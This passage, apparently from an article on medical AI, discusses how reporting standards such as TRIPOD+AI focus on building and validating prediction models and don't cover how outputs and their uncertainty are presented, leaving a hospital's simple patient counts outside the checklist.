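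Reporting standards have a similar gap. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. Gray and colleagues found that it and other protocols for medical AI don't consistently cover the uncertainty of a model's outputs or how a tool presents those outputs, because most focus on development and validation rather than use. Developers following TRIPOD+AI would report how they built and tested the invented model. A hospital that only counts past patients hasn't developed a prediction model, so the checklist doesn't apply to it, even if its doctors read the 18% as a forecast.
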